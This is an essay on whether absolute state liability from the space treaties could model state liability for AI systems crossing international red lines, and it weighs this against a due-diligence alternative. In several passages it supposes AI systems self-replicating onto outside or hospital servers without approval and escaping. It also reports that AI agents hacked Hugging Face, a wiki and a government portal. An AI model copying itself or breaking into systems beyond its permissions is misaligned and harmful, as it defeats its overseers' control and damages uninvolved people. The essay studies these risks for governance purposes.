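# Absolute State Liability for Private Space Activities as a Model for AI Red-Line Crossings

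## How the space treaties make states answer for private companies

Absolute liability for space activities is a rule of international law that requires a state to pay for damage that a rocket, satellite or other space object does on the ground in another country, without proof that anyone was at fault. The state must pay even when a private company built, owned and flew the object. The rule comes from the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 and the Liability Convention of 1972. Private companies also build and run the most capable AI systems, which raises the question of whether a similar rule could make states liable when one of those systems crosses an international red line.

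A red line is an agreed ban on a specific use or behaviour of AI that holds whatever the benefit of breaking it. A crossing occurs when an AI system, or someone using it, does what a red line forbids, whether or not damage follows. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an explainer on the OECD's AI policy site, separates forbidden uses from forbidden behaviours. A ban on using AI for mass surveillance of public spaces prohibits a use. The system may still be capable of the surveillance, but the rule binds the people who deploy it. A ban on autonomous self-replication, in which a system copies itself without human approval, prohibits a behaviour. Developers would have to build the system so that it never does this, even when instructed to, and show this before releasing it.

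The distinction between forbidden uses and forbidden behaviours matters for liability because a system may behave in a forbidden way without anyone having chosen it. If a design flaw leads a system to copy itself onto outside servers, a victim who had to prove fault would have to find it in the developer's engineering. The drafters of the space treaties faced a similar difficulty, since someone hurt by a falling rocket can seldom show why it fell.

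The space treaties distinguish between responsibility and liability, two words with similar ordinary meanings. International responsibility, covered by Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, is a state's duty to answer for conduct that breaches international law. International liability, covered by Article VII and the Liability Convention, is a state's duty to pay for damage, and it can arise even if nobody broke any law.

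### Article VI and the bargain behind it

Von der Dunk (2011) explains in *The Origins of Authorisation* that the ordinary rules of international law do not treat a private company's conduct as its state's conduct unless a specific link connects the act to the state. The state may still have to answer for its own lack of care in preventing or dealing with what the company did.

Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty departs from this. It makes states internationally responsible for "national activities in outer space", no matter whether government agencies or "non-governmental entities", such as companies, carry them out. They are also responsible for ensuring that these activities conform to the treaty. Private activities "shall require authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". The treaty does not define "national activities" or "appropriate", and lawyers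 have argued about both terms ever since.

The wording is a Cold War compromise. The Soviet Union wanted to keep private business out of space. The United States wanted the law to allow it, although it did not expect entrepreneurs to enter the field soon, and in 1962 it set up satellite communications through a government-driven monopoly, the Comsat Corporation. Von der Dunk summarizes the settlement as "private activity but public responsibility". Companies could go into space as long as some state answered for them. The UN General Assembly wrote this into a declaration of principles in December 1963, and the treaty's negotiators copied it almost word for word. The declaration had placed the duty to authorize and supervise on "the State concerned", which plainly meant the responsible state or one of them. The negotiators changed this to the "appropriate" state, which made it unclear whether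 only one state could qualify and how to identify it.

Jack Wright Nelson's *129 Words and the Weight of Worlds* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025) draws on a contemporary account by two NASA lawyers, Paul Dembling and Daniel Arons, who recorded that Article VI came almost verbatim from the Soviet draft and that the American draft had nothing comparable. The Soviet government, which had wanted no companies in space, therefore wrote the clause that governs them. The US delegate accepted the Soviet text on condition that "nongovernmental bodies corporate" became "nongovernmental entities", which ended the debate on the first two sentences. Two Soviet jurists, Gennady Zhukov and Yuri Kolosov, later explained that whether a country lets private firms operate in space is its internal affair, but that other countries should have to deal only with the state, which therefore carries the whole responsibility.

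### Rival readings of "national activities"

Most space lawyers follow the British-based scholar Bin Cheng, who called Article VI "almost revolutionary".

On Cheng's reading, a company's act in space automatically counts as the act of its state, so if the act breaches an international obligation, the state is in breach. Stotler (2025), in *Interpretation as Creation*, reconstructs Cheng's reasoning. Article VI makes states responsible for national activities *and* for assuring that those activities conform to the treaty. Treaties often require states to assure or ensure that private parties comply, and this normally amounts to due diligence, a duty to take reasonable measures. Because Article VI couples such a duty with a separate statement of responsibility, Cheng concluded that the separate statement must mean direct responsibility for the private act itself. The history of the US–Soviet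 bargain supported the same conclusion. He also argued that if "national activities" meant only a state's own activities, the article would repeat what customary law already provided, and interpreters presume that drafters avoid redundancy.

Cheng still needed a test for which private activities are "national", and he chose jurisdiction. Put simply, if a state has the legal authority to control a space activity, the activity is attributable to that state unless another state has a stronger jurisdictional link. Some writers preferred nationality alone. Others wanted to make a state responsible wherever it had taken part in the launch, so that responsibility and liability would always fall on the same state. Von der Dunk objects that this fails when a satellite is sold in orbit, because the buyer's state then has authority over the operator but took no part in the launch. In 2025, von der Dunk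 reported in *Technology and the Unique Challenges of Applying Law* a general assumption that "national activities" covers both activities from a state's territory and activities of its nationals, including companies. Several states can therefore be responsible for one satellite.

State practice gives this broad reading some support. The Moon Agreement of 1979 repeats Article VI and refers to private entities under a state's "jurisdiction", and the General Assembly adopted its text without a vote. But few states ratified it, and the major space powers mostly stayed out. National laws are better evidence. New Zealand, for instance, requires its own launch licences and payload permits for some activities overseas. Pedrazzi (2008), in *Outer Space, Liability for Damage*, suggests caution because a government that fears the broad reading will legislate for it even if it doubts that the reading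 is correct. He still accepts that such laws help to build a practice in its favour.

The most thorough opposition comes from Curtis Schmeichel, a diplomat who heads Canada's delegation to the legal subcommittee of the UN's space committee. In a 2010 book he complained that interpreters of Article VI almost never said what method they were using, and he worked through the rules of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties one at a time. He concluded that "national activities" means "activities of the nation". On that reading, a company's conduct counts only if the ordinary rules already attribute it to the state. Nelson finds some support for this in Article II, which forbids "national appropriation" of outer space. Lawyers often take that phrase to cover states acquiring territory, but not the actions of their nationals.

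Steven Bartz, a more recent critic, builds on Schmeichel by noting that the phrase "national activities" appears only in the first sentence of Article VI, while the sentence on authorization and supervision refers to the activities of non-governmental entities. He argues that a state therefore has only a procedural duty to authorize and supervise purely private missions, not a duty to assure that they conform to the treaty.

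Pedrazzi took a related position in earlier work, which his encyclopedia entry attributes to "at least one scholar". He based the state's responsibility on its duties to authorize and supervise. A state whose company violated space law could then always escape responsibility by showing that it had met those duties and that the company had acted beyond its control.

Stotler thinks that lawyers can reach either result with the same interpretive rules, and that choosing between them is partly a matter of policy. The choice matters most for a careful state. Suppose a government licensed a company properly and inspected it often, but the company still broke the treaty in a way no reasonable inspector would have caught. The government would be in breach on Cheng's reading but not on Pedrazzi's. Anyone who drafted an Article VI for AI would face the same choice, because a developer's system could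 cross a red line even if the government oversaw the developer conscientiously.

Nelson adds that if Schmeichel and Bartz are right, purely private missions may not need to conform to the Outer Space Treaty at all. Commercial providers now account for 70% of launches. He doubts that the loophole would be that wide in practice. A state cannot lawfully authorize a company to do what the state itself may not do, such as test weapons on the Moon, and if it fails to notice such a test, others can accuse it of failing to supervise. Authorizing and supervising the company might even make its conduct attributable to the state under the ordinary rules. This argument is convincing for violations that a regulator approved or should have seen, but it is much weaker when the state supervised carefully and the violation happened anyway.

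M. J. Durkee, whose work Nelson discusses, argues that if private missions count as national ones, companies can also help create customary international law. If a company publicly asserts a legal rule and acts on it, and its government does nothing, the silence counts as the government's acceptance of the rule.

### Liability and the launching State

Liability depends on a different test. Under Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty, a state is "internationally liable" for damage that a space object does to another party or its people if it launched the object, procured the launch, or provided the territory or facility for it. The drafters did not specify whether fault mattered or what defences a state might raise. Negotiators added those details five years later in the *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972), or Liability Convention. The United States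 and the Soviet Union signed it at the start, and China joined in 1988.

The Convention never mentions private launches, which became common only long afterwards. It applies to them mainly because a state whose territory is used for a launch counts as a launching State, whatever else that state did or failed to do. Perry (2025) points out in *To Boldly Go Where No Law Has Gone Before* that if a SpaceX rocket launched from Florida crashed abroad, the US government could owe compensation under the Convention, but SpaceX would not.

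The Sea Launch consortium launched rockets from the high seas, where no state has territory, and some writers have concluded from the Convention's wording that it does not cover private launches of this sort. The prevailing answer relies on Article VI. If a company's acts are its state's acts, then its state is the one "which launches". The entire claim of someone harmed by an ocean launch could therefore depend on the argument between Cheng and his critics.

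Article I of the Convention defines "damage" as death, injury or any other "impairment of health", and loss of or damage to property, whether the owner is a state, a person, a company or an intergovernmental organization. The harm has to be physical. Perry reads the definition as excluding purely economic loss and finds it unclear whether mental anguish counts as an impairment of health. Pedrazzi notes an ongoing debate over harm not caused by an impact, such as radio interference. Canada's claim over the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, the only one any state has made under the Convention, did not settle the status of clean-up costs.

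The term "space object" includes the object's component parts and its launch vehicle, and Pedrazzi reports that it also covers debris from dead satellites. "Launching" includes an attempted launch, so a rocket that never leaves the atmosphere still counts.

A state is a launching State if it launches the object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. Several states often qualify at once. In Perry's example, Germany and France build a satellite and launch it from Kazakhstan, and all three are launching States. "Procures" is the loosest of these terms, and von der Dunk lists proposed definitions that range from paying for a launch to licensing one. The status is also permanent, which von der Dunk summarizes as "once a launching state, always a launching state". Selling the satellite to a foreign operator does not end the status, even though the original state may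 no longer have any legal control over the satellite.

### When a launching State must pay

Under Article II, a launching State is "absolutely liable to pay compensation" for damage that its space object causes on the surface of the earth or to aircraft in flight. The claimant has to show the damage, the identity of the launching State and the causal link between the object and the damage, but does not have to show fault. Perry would call this strict liability because a narrow defence exists. The correction is fair, but lawyers still use the treaty's term, "absolute".

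Von der Dunk gives two reasons for making liability absolute. First, a fault rule would require victims and their governments to work out why a space object had failed, and they might lack the technology to do so. Second, the drafters regarded spaceflight as close to an ultra-hazardous activity, often at the limit of what even the most advanced states could manage. Pedrazzi, who considers absolute liability "quite unique" in international law, stresses that it protects innocent bystanders.

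A different rule applies when one state's space object damages another's away from the surface of the earth, or harms people or property on board. Under Article III, the launching State pays only if the damage is "due to its fault" or the fault of people it is responsible for. Both sides chose to be in space, and the drafters could treat them as technological equals. But the drafters did not define fault. Pedrazzi and von der Dunk observe that no clear standard of diligence exists for orbit, so a claimant has little basis for judging an operator's conduct. Anyone who prefers a fault rule for AI would have to supply a standard of diligence for it.

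Article IV covers collisions in space that harm a third state. If satellites belonging to states A and B collide and the wreckage falls on a town in state C, A and B are jointly and severally liable, so C may demand full compensation from either. C need not prove fault because the damage is on the ground. If the wreckage struck C's satellite instead, C would have to show that A or B was at fault. A and B divide the cost between themselves according to their degree of fault, or equally if they cannot establish it.

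Article V makes states that launch an object together jointly and severally liable, and it counts a state that only provided the territory as a participant. In Perry's example, a victim could claim full compensation from Kazakhstan. Kazakhstan could then seek indemnity from France and Germany, and the three might have agreed in advance how to split the cost, but no such agreement can reduce what the victim may claim from any one of them.

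Article VI of the Convention (not to be confused with Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty) provides the defence. A launching State escapes absolute liability to the extent that it proves that the claimant State, or the people it represents, caused the damage wholly or partly through gross negligence or through an act or omission intended to do harm. Ordinary carelessness by the victim is not enough. The launching State cannot plead that it took every precaution, and Perry notes that it remains liable even if an outsider seizes control of the object.

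A launching State loses this narrow defence entirely if the damage resulted from activities it conducted in breach of international law, including the UN Charter and the Outer Space Treaty. For damage on the ground, such a breach therefore affects only whether the State may reduce what it owes by pointing to the victim's own conduct, not whether it is liable.

Article VII of the Convention excludes the launching State's own nationals, as well as foreigners who are taking part in the operation of the object or who are close to a planned launch or recovery area at that State's invitation. They have to rely on national law, which can be less generous. An American whose house a US government rocket destroyed would have to prove negligence or other wrongful conduct under the Federal Tort Claims Act, while a Canadian with the same loss could benefit from absolute liability through the Canadian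 government. An AI treaty with the same exclusion would not protect a developer's compatriots, who may be many of the developer's users.

### How a state claims

Only states can bring claims under the Convention. Under Article VIII, the victim's state of nationality may claim first. If it does not, the state where the damage happened may claim, and after that the state where the victim permanently resides. The injured person or company has no standing, and the company that caused the injury is not a defendant. Perry regards this as the regime's most important weakness, because liability that bypasses the party at fault loses much of its power to deter. National laws that let a government recover the compensation from the operator restore some of that power.

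The claimant state presents its claim through diplomatic channels or, if it has no diplomatic relations with the launching State, through another state or the UN Secretary-General (Article IX). It has one year to do so from the damage or from the identification of the launching State (Article X). If it did not know those facts, the year runs from when it learned of them or from when it could reasonably have been expected to learn of them through due diligence, whichever is earlier. The limit applies even if the full extent of the damage is still unknown, but the claimant may revise its claim until one year after the extent becomes clear.

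Under Article XI, neither the claimant state nor the victims have to exhaust the remedies in the launching State's courts before the state brings a claim, although international law often requires this step. They may sue in those courts, but the state cannot then pursue a claim under the Convention for the same damage.

Article XII requires the launching State to restore the victim to "the condition which would have existed if the damage had not occurred", in accordance with international law and "the principles of justice and equity". The Convention sets no limit on the amount. Perry infers that Article XII rules out punitive damages, since the payment is based on the harm. Under Article XIII, the launching State normally pays in the claimant State's currency.

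If diplomacy does not settle the claim within a year of the claimant's notice that it has submitted its documents, either side may request a Claims Commission (Article XIV). Each side appoints one member within two months, and they choose the chair jointly. If they cannot agree on a chair within four months, either may ask the UN Secretary-General to appoint one within another two months. A state cannot block the process by refusing to appoint its member, because the chair can then sit alone. The Commission decides whether the claim is valid and how much the launching State should pay, normally within a year. If every period runs to its limit without an extension, a claimant might wait about two and a half years from its notice to the award. The two sides share the Commission's expenses equally unless it decides otherwise.

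The Claims Commission's award, however, binds the parties only if they have agreed that it should. Otherwise it is a recommendation, which Article XIX obliges them to "consider in good faith". The Commission must give reasons and publish its decision, so any refusal to pay would be public, but nobody could compel payment. Pedrazzi describes the procedure as a reinforced form of conciliation, close to arbitration, and identifies it as the main flaw in a regime whose liability rules he admires. The procedure is untested because no Claims Commission has ever sat.

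If damage endangers people on a large scale, Article XXI of the Convention requires the parties, and the launching State in particular, to examine whether they can give rapid assistance if the injured state asks. Intergovernmental organizations can also accept the Convention's duties. If one of them fails to pay within six months, the claimant may claim payment from the member states that are parties to the Convention. Any party may withdraw on one year's notice.

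### Why Article VI does not impose absolute liability

States' absolute liability for private space companies comes from Article II of the Liability Convention, which does not require a violation. People often cite Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty as the source, but the word "absolute" does not appear in that treaty. Article VI concerns whether a state has kept its obligations and contains no rule on compensation for accidents. According to Von der Dunk, a state is responsible for damage under Article VI only if the damage resulted from a national activity and itself involved a violation of the treaty.

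The confusion is easy to understand because the responsible state and the liable state are the same for most private launches. Perry introduces Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty with the word "accordingly", as though it followed from Article VI, whereas Pedrazzi stresses that the text does not explicitly connect them. The Liability Convention's own Article VI, on defences, probably adds to the confusion because it uses the phrase "absolute liability".

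A breach of the Outer Space Treaty and a duty to pay compensation can each arise without the other. If a private rocket stage falls through a roof in a foreign country, the launching State owes full compensation even if the company held every licence, followed every rule, and no one breached the treaty. If a company places a nuclear weapon in orbit, which Article IV of the treaty forbids states to do, then on the prevailing reading the company's state is in breach from that moment. But if the weapon harms nobody, no other state has a claim under the Liability Convention, because there is no damage to compensate.

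Many crossings of an AI red line would, like the weapon in orbit, break a rule without injuring anyone. If a system copied itself to an outside server and engineers found and deleted the copy the same afternoon, it would have crossed the line but might have injured no one. The state behind the developer would already be in breach under a rule modelled on Article VI, as Cheng read it, but would owe nothing under a rule modelled on the Liability Convention.

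## The case for absolute state liability

A state would owe compensation only for red-line crossings that cause damage. The argument for making this liability absolute is that a victim abroad cannot inspect the AI system, but the developer's home state can. The home state is the one where the developer has its seat and whose government can regulate it.

### Why a victim should not have to prove fault

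Suppose an AI system run by its developer in one country copies itself onto a hospital's servers in another, and the hospital's equipment fails. Under a fault rule, the hospital or its government would have to show what the developer did wrong in training, testing or containing the system, but the developer holds the training records, the logs and the system itself. Under the Liability Convention, victims on the ground do not have to prove fault when a space object causes the damage.

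Proving that a government supervised badly may be harder still. Perry considers an American victim who sues a US space regulator for licensing a launch that should not have gone ahead. Courts tend to treat licensing as a discretionary function, for which the government is immune. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), that immunity defeated claims that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had negligently certified airplanes later involved in accidents. Under *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the immunity does not apply when officials ignored a course of action that the law prescribed. Even then, the victim has to find negligence in a very complex process, and a court may decide that the company, not the regulator, caused the injury. Perry thinks the victim's chances are slim. The immunity comes from US law, so it would not protect the United States from another state's treaty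 claim, but that state would have the same trouble finding the regulator's mistake.

Absolute liability does not help a victim who cannot prove causation. The hospital would still have to show that this system caused the damage and where the system came from. Investigators can examine rocket debris, but a program running on a hijacked server may leave little evidence.

The other argument for sparing the victim is fairness. People under a falling rocket stage took no part in the launch and gain little from it. US domestic launch law similarly distinguishes participants from outsiders. Section 50914 of Title 51 of the U.S. Code, *Liability insurance and financial responsibility requirements*, requires the launch company, its customers and their contractors to waive claims against one another, so that each bears its own losses. Outsiders keep their claims, and the company must carry insurance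 to meet them.

The fairness argument is weaker for AI than for rockets because many people abroad use AI systems and benefit from them. Perry notes that under American tort law, courts may hold people strictly liable for an abnormally dangerous activity only until it becomes "a matter of common usage". Running a system that can copy itself without permission is not common usage, unlike asking a chatbot for a recipe. The argument therefore supports absolute liability for damage from red-line crossings much more strongly than absolute liability for everything an AI system does.

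### Why the home state should pay

If it passes the necessary laws, a developer's home state can inspect the developer's offices and order it to stop a training run, which a foreign government cannot do. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025) describes US powers over launch companies. Anyone launching from US territory needs a licence, and so do US citizens launching from abroad. The FAA reviews the safety of the flight, the payload, the insurance, the environmental effects and any conflict with foreign policy or international obligations. It can inspect sites, suspend or revoke licences, and impose penalties of up to $100,000 per violation, with each day counting separately. In 2024 it proposed $633,009 in penalties against SpaceX over two launches in 2023.

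The FAA aims to keep the public's risk from launches to a small fraction of the risks that people accept in daily life, such as those from traffic, rather than to remove it entirely. That is a reasonable policy, but it means that the government decides how much danger its companies' rockets will pose to foreigners, who have no vote in the decision. A government that licensed advanced AI systems would make the same kind of decision. If it accepts a small chance of disaster on other people's behalf, it is hard to see why those people should bear the loss when a disaster happens and nobody has been careless.

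A state that must pay also has a financial reason to supervise. When Congress made launch insurance compulsory in 1988, the government's treaty responsibilities were part of the motive, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress also wanted to promote the industry, and it had already set up licensing in 1984.

Perry raises the possibility of a race to the bottom, in which countries compete for launch business by weakening their rules. Absolute liability makes that strategy more expensive. A country that attracted AI developers with light oversight would have to pay for their accidents even if it had met some modest standard of care.

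Perry objects that the rule can also burden a government that did nothing wrong and discourage it too much. After the same accident, a conscientious government would owe as much as a negligent one. Defenders can answer that the negligent government should expect more accidents, and that either government can recover money from the company. Perry accepts the rule as a way of compensating victims, because governments have an "unrivaled capacity" to pay. A developer might be insolvent by the time a foreign victim won a judgment, or have no assets the victim could reach.

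Under absolute liability, a claimant would have to prove only the damage and its cause. The state would be liable even if a private company had acted on its own, or if the company's AI system had done something nobody told it to do.

Governments have already rejected the excuse that the machine is to blame when the machine is a weapon, at least in principle. In 2019 a group of government experts, meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, produced 11 guiding principles on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. One principle is that accountability cannot pass to machines. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (Pacholska, 2022) describes the list as tentative and notes that the experts could not agree on what an autonomous weapon was. The principle also leaves open whether the commander,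 the manufacturer or the state should pay. In 2022 the group added that a state is responsible for its internationally wrongful acts involving such weapons. Because this requires a wrongful act by a state, it doesn't help someone injured in an accident by a private company's system.

### How the state's debt reaches the company

If the state paid and the company lost nothing, absolute liability would amount to a subsidy. National space laws deal with this through licences, compulsory insurance and recourse, which is the state's right to recover from the company what it has paid to victims. Some also cap the company's liability.

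In the United States, a company may not begin a licensed launch until it shows, through insurance or in some other way, that it can pay for the "maximum probable loss". The FAA's current rules, *Financial Responsibility for Licensed and Permitted Activities* in the eCFR, define this as the greatest loss reasonably expected from the launch. For injuries and damage to outsiders, the FAA counts losses that have at least a one in ten million chance of occurring. Section 50914 caps the required amount at $500 million for outsiders' claims and $100 million for damage to government property, or at the most insurance available on the world market at a reasonable cost, if that is less.

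The required sums are usually much lower than the ceiling. An industry committee said in the FAA's *Part 440 Financial Responsibility Aerospace Rulemaking Committee* (2024) that they are often around $100 million. It considered $300 million to $400 million unreasonable and most likely unachievable across the industry. It also asked the FAA to count only losses with at least a one-in-a-million chance of occurring, which would exclude the rarest and worst accidents and reduce the cover companies need.

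The policy must cover the government as well as the company, so that the company's insurer can pay claims for which the government is liable. It must also pay from the first dollar of a claim. If the company breaks the policy's conditions, the insurer may refuse to cover the company but must still cover everyone else the policy protects, including the government. With AI, this last requirement would be valuable to the home state, because a developer that crossed a red line might well have broken its insurer's conditions too.

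The current section 50915, reprinted in PolicyRisk's *Paying Claims Exceeding Liability Insurance and Financial Responsibility Requirements*, provides for the government to pay successful claims against the launch company above the insured sum, up to a further $1.5 billion, adjusted for inflation since 1989. The GAO, Congress's audit office, put the adjusted figure at about $3 billion in 2013, and it is higher now. Congress has to fund the payment, and the government will not cover wilful misconduct by the licensee. The scheme applies to licences for which the FAA receives a complete application by September 30, 2028. The launch company must pay any claims beyond the government's share, as Alicia Puente Cackley of the GAO explained in testimony to Congress.

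Suppose a licensed rocket with $100 million of required insurance causes $2 billion of damage abroad, and the victims sue the company successfully. The insurer pays $100 million and the government, if Congress agrees, pays the remaining $1.9 billion. The company loses its rocket and perhaps its licence, but pays nothing for the damage beyond its premiums. If the victims' government claims under the Liability Convention instead, the United States owes the full $2 billion whether or not Congress has set money aside. Under the FAA's rules, a licensee keeps "ultimate responsibility" for losses that the United States suffers, except for this middle band of outsiders' claims. The American system is therefore much better at making money available to victims than at making a company pay for a very large accident.

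The compulsory insurance also ends before the state's exposure to liability does. For an orbital launch, US regulations (eCFR) require cover until 30 days after the payload separates or 30 days after ignition, whichever is later. The United States remains a launching State for as long as the object exists, so it would still be liable if a satellite fell on a foreign town ten years later, when the compulsory policy would have expired.

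According to Perry, the Netherlands' Space Activities Act of 2007 prohibits space activities without a licence from the economics minister and requires licensees to carry insurance. If the Dutch state has to compensate foreign victims under the space treaties, it can recover the money from the operator only up to the insured amount and must bear the rest itself.

The United Kingdom also gives the government a right of recourse, and its Space Industry Act of 2018 makes operators strictly liable for injury and damage on the ground, so victims can sue them directly without proving fault. A similar law for AI would help victims who share the developer's nationality, whom a treaty modelled on the Liability Convention would exclude.

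The licence and the right of recourse would be fairly easy to copy for AI, but insurance would be harder. The FAA can estimate a maximum probable loss because engineers can simulate where a rocket's debris might fall and who lives there. The estimate depends on assumptions that the industry committee complained it could not check, but there is at least a method. Nobody has a comparable way to calculate the largest loss with a one in ten million chance from an AI system that might copy itself or attack a power grid. A regulator would probably have to choose a sum based on what insurers would sell, and the state would bear any loss above it. Cover would also have to last as long as the system, or any copy of it, was running.

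*Space Liability*, by Bratu, Makapela and colleagues, is a set of short essays from the International Institute of Space Law. In it, Lulu Makapela argues that states need insurance rules to avoid taking on their private operators' debts, but that the expense can keep out new entrants, particularly in developing countries. She suggests that governments share the risk or offer financial guarantees. High insurance premiums could likewise favour the largest AI developers.

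### Who has proposed strict liability for states

The closest proposals concern autonomous weapons. In *War Torts*, Crootof (2016) starts from cases in which such a weapon sinks a cruise ship or destroys a village although nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. Under existing international law, no individual is criminally liable without wilful action. Crootof turns to the state instead, and the article includes a section headed "The Argument for Strict Liability". In a later article with the same main title, Crootof (2022) extends the complaint to war in general, where no one is liable for lawful acts that unintentionally harm civilians.

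Hammond (2015), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Problem of State Accountability*, prefers state liability to individual liability because the state is best placed to minimize violations by its weapons and seems the most morally culpable party. He thinks the present legal system is poorly equipped to hold states to account and needs changing. His argument supports holding states liable, but not necessarily holding them liable without fault.

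Pacholska argues, more conservatively, that military AI raises no unique problems for the law of state responsibility, because a commander still authorizes the use of each weapon. If armies ever deploy fully autonomous weapons that can change their own rules of operation, she suggests treating them much like state organs, so that whatever the weapons do counts as the state's own act.

One of her examples shows how much that would leave unsettled. An army base uses an automated defence system to spot armed people approaching. Villagers fleeing an attack at night carry machetes for protection and ignore the warnings. In one version, sentries wrongly confirm that the villagers are hostile, and the commander approves the attack. In the other, a fully autonomous system fires by itself. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake like this violates the rule against attacking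 civilians. If it does not, the state has done nothing wrongful, so attributing the attack to it gives the villagers' families no legal claim, though they might receive a voluntary payment. Under absolute liability, the families would not need to prove that the mistake was unlawful.

All of these proposals concern weapons that a state's own forces chose to use. The space treaties are the main precedent for extending the proposals to private developers.

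A 2026 funding proposal on Manifund, a website where researchers seek grants, connects space law with private AI developers. A lawyer who advises companies on the EU's AI Act is seeking $28,000 to begin studying what AI governance could learn from commercial space law, which the proposal calls "structurally isomorphic" to frontier AI. The proposal reports no results. The tools to be studied, such as compulsory insurance, directors' duties and contractual audit rights, would mostly discipline companies directly and would not make states pay.

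The proposal's claim that the space and AI industries both operate without clear territorial jurisdiction is doubtful. AI developers have offices, staff and data centres in particular countries, and rockets usually take off from some state's territory. The case for state liability depends on these territorial ties, because it would make little sense to hold a government liable for a company that no government could control.

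According to the proposal, people working on AI governance have made almost no use of space law. Nobody seems to have worked out in detail how absolute state liability would apply to AI red lines.

### What an AI version would say

In plain words, a treaty that copied the space rule might contain these clauses:

1. Each state licenses the companies on its territory that develop or run advanced AI systems, and supervises them for as long as the systems are in use.
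2. If one of these systems crosses a red line and the crossing kills or injures people or damages property in another country, the home state pays full compensation. The claimant must prove the crossing, the damage, the link between them and the identity of the home state, but not fault.
3. The home state cannot defend itself by showing that it supervised carefully, that the company broke its licence, that an outsider took control, or that the system acted without instructions.
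4. The home state pays less only to the extent that the claimant state or its people caused the damage deliberately or through gross negligence.
5. If several states qualify as home states, the victim's state may claim the whole sum from any of them.
6. Those who took part in deploying the system can claim for damage arising from that deployment only if they prove fault.
7. The home state requires companies to carry insurance and may recover from them what it has paid. The victim's claim does not depend on whether it does so.

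The second clause departs from the Liability Convention, which covers any damage by a space object, whether or not anyone broke a rule. Without the red-line requirement, states would owe compensation for every injury that followed from a chatbot's bad medical advice. But the requirement means the claimant must also prove a crossing, and the developer may again hold the evidence. For instance, only the developer's internal logs may show whether a system copied itself without human approval. A drafter could address this by adding a presumption that a crossing occurred whenever the home state failed to produce the logs.

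The third clause would probably meet the most resistance, because governments would have to pay for what criminals did with stolen software. Hijacking a satellite is difficult, but a thief who obtains an AI model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can run copies of it anywhere. Space law partly addresses this problem by regulating transfers that a company makes openly. Perry reports that Austria and Denmark may require permission before an operator transfers a space object, and that Denmark can make the new owner promise to reimburse the state for any liability. A home state could impose the same condition on a sale of model weights, but it would have no buyer to bind if a thief took them or the developer published them for anyone to download.

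The sixth clause adapts the Convention's split between absolute liability for damage on the ground and fault liability for damage in space. That split depends mainly on where the damage occurs, but an AI system has no equivalent of the earth's surface. The same data centre may serve the developer, its business customers and a hospital that has never dealt with either, so a treaty would have to distinguish people by what they did.

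The FAA's launch rules already do this by defining a third party as anyone other than those involved in the launch, such as the licensee, its customers, their contractors and the crew. Applied unchanged to AI, that definition would exclude far too many people, because anyone who subscribes to an AI service is a customer. The sixth clause excludes fewer people. A bank that gives an AI agent control of its computers, and loses its records when the agent crosses a red line, has taken part in that deployment and would have to prove fault. If a copy of the agent then escapes and damages a hospital, the hospital is a bystander, even if its doctors use the same company's chatbot to draft letters.

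For the bank, the treaty would need a standard of care, which the Liability Convention never defined for satellites. Gabriele Redigonda, in another essay in Bratu and colleagues, proposes filling this gap in space law with non-binding guidelines, such as those the UN's space committee adopted in 2019 on the long-term sustainability of space activities. Courts and arbitrators could measure a state's diligence against them, and the guidelines might eventually become binding custom. Technical standards for testing and containing AI systems could serve the same purpose, once governments had agreed on them.

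## The case for a duty of care instead

A standard of care could govern every claim against a home state, not only claims by people who took part in a deployment. Some international lawyers would hold states to due diligence, a duty to take reasonable measures against foreseeable cross-border harm. A state breaches this duty by being careless. If an AI system injures people abroad even though its home state acted as a competent government should, the state owes them nothing.

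A duty of care rests on the idea that a government should answer for its own conduct. It can write licensing rules, hire inspectors and order a company to stop, but it cannot guarantee how a complex AI system will behave.

### What a diligent state has to do

The leading judgment is the International Court of Justice (ICJ)'s 1949 decision in *Corfu Channel*. In 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. The Court held Albania responsible because its government must have known about the mines and had warned nobody, though the Court did not find that Albania had laid them. It said a state must not "allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights.

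*'Handle with Care'* (Coco and Dias, 2024) applies this ruling to AI, together with another rule of customary law, the no-harm rule. That rule requires a state to prevent activities on its territory from causing significant harm to people, property or the environment in other countries, as far as it feasibly can. It applies even if the activities are lawful, as training an AI model usually is. The standard text on this duty is the *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) by the International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies and develops international law.

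Under *Corfu Channel*, a state is responsible only if it knew, or should have known, about the harmful act. In an example from Coco and Dias, companies in state A use facial recognition on ethnic groups in state B whose faces were missing from the training data. Researchers have documented that AI can fail outside its training data, so state A should have known that the software might violate those people's rights.

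The no-harm rule is easier to trigger because it applies once science has revealed a risk, and states must keep up with the science. In 2026, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, 700 OpenAI agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI has admitted that its agents also hijacked a German wiki and broke into a non-public Australian government portal. A government that hosts such developers would now struggle to argue that it could not foresee an escape.

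The state must also have been able to act. Due diligence does not require a state to do the impossible, and it allows a poor state to do less than a rich one. But Coco and Dias add that every state must acquire the minimum governmental apparatus it needs. A wealthy government that hosts leading developers therefore cannot use ignorance as a defence if it has never hired anyone who can test an AI model.

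The worse the possible harm, the more care a state owes to prevent it. The Commission's definition of risk includes both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm. Coco and Dias think that even the slightest chance of error calls for the utmost care when AI controls power systems in nuclear facilities. They recommend measures including impact assessments, testing, continued oversight and human involvement. Since a red line marks a danger that governments have already agreed is unacceptable, a state should have to take great care to prevent a crossing.

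The Commission's articles turn part of this duty into a procedure. A state must require prior authorization for a hazardous activity and base its decision on an assessment of the possible cross-border harm. If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, the state must notify the states likely to suffer it, send them the technical information behind the assessment, and wait up to six months for their response before it decides. In an emergency it must warn them without delay. These steps suit a chemical plant near a border, where the states at risk are easy to identify. An AI system that can copy itself could end up in any country with an internet connection, so the home state might have to notify almost every government.

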